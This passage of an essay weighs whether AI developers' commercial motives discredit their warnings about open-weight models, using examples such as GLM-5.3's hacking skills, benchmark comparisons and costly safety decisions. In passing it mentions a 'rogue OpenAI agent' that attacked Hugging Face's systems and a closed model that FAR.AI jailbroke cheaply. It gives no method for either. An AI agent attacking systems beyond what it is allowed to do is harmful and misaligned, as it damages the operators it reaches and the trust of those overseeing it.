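Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing is less open to the charge of self-interest than a licence for every large model would be. It covers closed models too and exempts less capable models built by startups and universities, so the startup in the example above would probably pay nothing. It could still burden companies that publish very capable models the most, but whether that is unfair depends on what the tests find.

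### Why motive doesn't settle the argument

Whether GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on a browser doesn't depend on what Anthropic gains from saying it can. A company that makes smoke alarms profits when people fear fires, but one can still find out whether its alarms save lives by comparing houses that have them with houses that don't.

A commercial motive isn't enough to refute a claim, since companies on both sides of the debate have one. Anthropic gains if people believe that open weights help attackers more than defenders, and Nvidia gains if they believe the opposite. Dismissing both companies' arguments for this reason doesn't settle whether open weights help attackers or defenders more.

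Some people also hold these views when they have little to gain or something to lose. Axios reported that in July more than 1,100 AI employees, including people at Meta and Google DeepMind, joined a petition asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow frontier AI. The petition was about the pace of development in general, but it suggests that fear of advanced AI isn't just a sales tactic of closed developers.

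### When motive does matter

Motive matters when people have to take a company's word for something. A warning is informative only if the company would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new open model is dangerous. A competitor would warn about it 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe, because the warning helps the competitor's sales. That warning should raise the estimate only to about 22%. A warning from an independent tester who would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones should raise it to about 69%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a commercial motive can make a true warning almost worthless as evidence until someone checks it.

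A company can also mislead people with accurate results by choosing what to compare. Fasano and colleagues, at Anthropic, write that GLM-5.3 differs from other frontier models because Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards". They compared it with Claude, and would probably have found a smaller difference with Grok 4.5, the closed model that FAR.AI jailbroke cheaply. Their findings on GLM-5.3's hacking skills deserve more trust, because CAISI's tests support them.

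Supporters of open weights select evidence too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* comes from DeepLearning.AI, the education company Ng founded. It plays down the alarm about open models by citing Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench. But the article is about GLM-5.3, which it reports scored 54.4% on that benchmark, compared with Kimi K3's 32.2%.

Outsiders can't check some of the labs' claims. Anthropic reports how much misuse of Claude it has detected and stopped, but only Anthropic can search its logs for misuse it missed. Meta's claim that Muse Spark Open has strong safeguards is easier to test, because anyone with enough hardware can download the model and attack it.

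A company's motives also help predict what it will do next. In 2024 Zuckerberg's most reassuring argument was that Meta had no reason to close its models because it didn't sell access to them. By 2026 Meta was offering developers access through its own API, which competes with every host that runs Muse Spark Open. His promise to keep releasing "some" models is therefore less secure than it would have been in 2024, even if he is just as sincere.

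### Choices that cost something

The best evidence against self-interest is a company sticking to a decision that loses it money or influence. Anthropic made such a decision in February 2026, when it refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Anthropic sued, and in March a judge blocked the blacklisting. In late July a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, was still attacking the company as hostile to the military.

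That refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up business for a principle. But the refusal was about surveillance and weapons, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's views on open weights are equally disinterested. Anthropic could also afford the loss. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and some customers may have liked it more for refusing.

Closed developers also lose customers over their safeguards. After Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported fears that the guardrails on American models would drive customers to Chinese ones. A company interested only in sales would loosen its safeguards. They may also protect it from lawsuits and bad publicity, though, which would make the net loss smaller than it looks. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger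 evidence against the charge of self-interest, because the company had planned to launch the model within weeks.

Z.ai gave up little by delaying GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, since subscribers could already pay to use the model. Its motives would have been clearer if it had extended the delay after a bad test result while Moonshot was gaining users.

Closed developers could offer a better test of their motives by publishing an old model once open models had clearly overtaken it. The release would add little danger if people could already download something stronger. A developer might still fear that attackers would use the old weights to find jailbreaks for its newer models, but it could let independent testers check whether this works. If the testers found no problem and the developer still refused to publish, its remaining reasons would probably be commercial.

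For companies that favour open weights, the equivalent is to withhold a model they badly want to release. Meta has given its board the power to approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg describes Meta as a "founder-controlled company", so the board's independence will be easier to judge if it ever stops a release that he supports.
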